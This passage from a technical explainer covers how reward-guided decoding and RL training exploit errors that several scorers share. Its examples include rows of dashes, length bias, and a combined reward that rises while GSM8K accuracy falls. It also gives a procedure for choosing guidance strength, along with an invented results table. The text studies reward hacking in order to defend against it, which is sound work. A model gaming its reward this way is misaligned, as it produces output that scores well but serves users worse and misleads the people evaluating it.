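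In the earlier example of two tokens, a scorer rated the unsuitable one higher by 0.05, which put the crossover at β ≈ 106. Suppose three other scorers rate the suitable token higher by 0.05. The average of the four then favors the suitable token by 0.025, and the unsuitable one can't overtake it at any β. But if all four rate the unsuitable token higher by 0.05, the crossover stays at β ≈ 106.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly splits the errors of a group of judges into two parts. One part shifts the average score, so a search can exploit it. The other makes the judges disagree but cancels out in the average. Averaging can be refined by subtracting a penalty when the scorers disagree. This helps against text that only one scorer overrates, but not against a row of dashes that four scorers all overrate, because they agree about it.

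*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished responses. Optimizing for one reward model did not improve the score from another trained on the same data, so their errors were at least partly different. Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained with different random seeds and not just fine-tuned with different ones. But some kinds of exploitation remained, because every member made similar mistakes.

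*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes the same limit in training a model on math problems. The reward curve was smoother with several evaluator models than with one, but late in training the combined reward kept rising while true accuracy on GSM8K fell. The model had apparently found answers that all the evaluators scored highly.

These experiments don't include token-level guidance, where ensembles also take a lot of compute. A decoder that scores 10 candidates for each of 128 tokens makes 1,280 evaluations per response, and four scorers raise that to 5,120. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less compute. Several scorers can share one network and differ only in a final layer or in small trainable additions called LoRA adapters. The adapters worked better against reward hacking in a comparison the paper cites, perhaps because they let the scorers differ more.

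A second scorer can also correct a bias in the first, but only if the developer knows about the bias. When Mudgal and colleagues guided a model toward helpful and harmless responses, the responses became longer. Adding a scorer that penalized length kept the length unchanged but lowered the win rate against the base model. Either some of the longer responses were better, or the judge also favored length.

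*SyRuP* combines a trained reward with a measure of how much the system prompt, compared with a neutral prompt, changes the base model's preference for each token. These two signals are less likely to share errors than two reward models trained on the same comparisons. But the decoder uses a weighted sum of them, so a large enough error in either can still determine which token is chosen.

### Scoring less often

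Mudgal and colleagues' blockwise version of Controlled Decoding scores text less often. The base model writes K continuations of M tokens each, and the prefix scorer picks the one with the highest score. The program adds that block to the text and repeats this until a chosen block ends the response. With one-token blocks, the method would be selection among sampled tokens, and with blocks as long as the response, it would be best-of-n.

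The best-of-n bound applies to each choice, so for a response of L tokens

KL divergence ≤ ⌈L/M⌉ · (log K − (K − 1)/K)

where ⌈L/M⌉ is the number of blocks. With K = 6, three blocks add at most 2.9 nats, about the same as best-of-50 for a whole response.

Mudgal and colleagues compared the methods at equal KL divergence, up to 10 nats, by varying the guidance strength for token-by-token guidance and K for the others. PaLM 2-L, a larger model that did not guide the decoding, judged whether the responses were more helpful and harmless than the base model's. Token-by-token guidance did little better than models trained with the same reward. Blockwise selection did much better with both types of prefix scorer but did not match best-of-n with either. Its KL figures are upper bounds, so its true advantage over token-by-token guidance may be larger.

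The method can still do poorly when the scorer is noisy. When the goal was longer responses, blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 matched best-of-50, but blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse, probably because its length predictions were noisier. Token-by-token guidance worked well on this task, where the reward was simple and exact, and had a better tradeoff than the training-based methods. It did poorly when the reward was a learned approximation of human preferences. This pattern is consistent with exploitation, but noise in the prefix scorers could also explain it.

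Mudgal and colleagues generally got a better win rate at the same KL divergence with longer blocks, up to the 32 tokens they tested. This supports scoring less often, but the comparison makes short blocks look worse than they are. It uses an upper bound on the divergence, which overstates it more for short blocks because short continuations are often identical, and then the choice between them changes little.

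This shifts computation from the scorer to the base model. For 128 tokens, with K = 6 and M = 32, the base model generates 768 tokens and the scorer makes only 24 evaluations. The user also has to wait for a whole block before seeing any of it.

Like best-of-n, blockwise selection protects best against text that the base model rarely writes. In the earlier example of dashes, a row of 32 dashes would appear among six opening blocks only 0.6% of the time, whereas the token-by-token decoder wrote dashes in about two thirds of its responses. Blockwise selection protects less against common flaws. If 5% of the base model's blocks contain a stock phrase that the scorer overrates, six draws will include such a block 26% of the time, and four rounds of six draws will include one 71% of the time.

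### Choosing the guidance strength

All these remedies leave some errors in the scorer, so the choice of β still matters. Khanov and colleagues tuned β on the guiding scorer's own reward. This method can miss exploitation, even on held-out prompts, because exploitation raises that reward too.

The invented results below show how this can go wrong. A judge not used to guide decoding compares each guided response with an unguided one on 500 prompts.

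| β | Average proxy score | Judge prefers the guided response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 61% |
| 20 | 0.77 | 60% |
| 40 | 0.81 | 52% |
| 80 | 0.79 | 41% |

Tuning on the proxy score would select β = 40, which avoids the decline at 80, but nearly all the benefit is gone at 40. The judge's preferences suggest β = 10.

In Khanov and colleagues' GPT-4 comparisons, guided responses did well against greedy decoding. But against ordinary sampling from the same model's most likely tokens, GPT-4 rated them at least as high in only 54.33% of cases. If more than 9% of these comparisons were ties, the guided responses lost more often than they won.

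A safer procedure for choosing β has six steps:

1. Set aside two groups of prompts that resemble real use and that played no part in training the scorer. Use one for choosing β and keep the other for a final check.
2. Choose an independent measure, such as human raters or a judge trained on different data. If it is a model, compare some of its judgements with people's, and check whether it favors the same cues as the scorer, such as length.
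3. Generate responses at several strengths, from zero to well past the expected best. Keep the candidate list, sampling method and length limit the same as in real use.
4. Record the proxy score and the independent measure at each strength, along with length and repetition. If the proxy score keeps rising after the independent measure has begun to fall, the decoder is probably exploiting the scorer.
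5. Choose the smallest β whose independent result is within one standard error of the best. In the table, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so β = 10 qualifies and β = 5 doesn't.
6. Compare the chosen strength with no guidance on the second group of prompts. The best of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate, so the gain will often be smaller here.

An average can hide rare failures. If guidance turns 1% of responses into dashes, the win rate falls by at most one percentage point, which is less than the standard error in the example. A better way to find these failures is to read the responses on which the scorer and the judge disagree most.

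Testing six strengths on 500 prompts requires generating 3,000 responses, because samples can't be reused here as they are in HedgeTune. A new base model, scorer or candidate list, or a longer response limit, can shift the best β, so each change requires another sweep.
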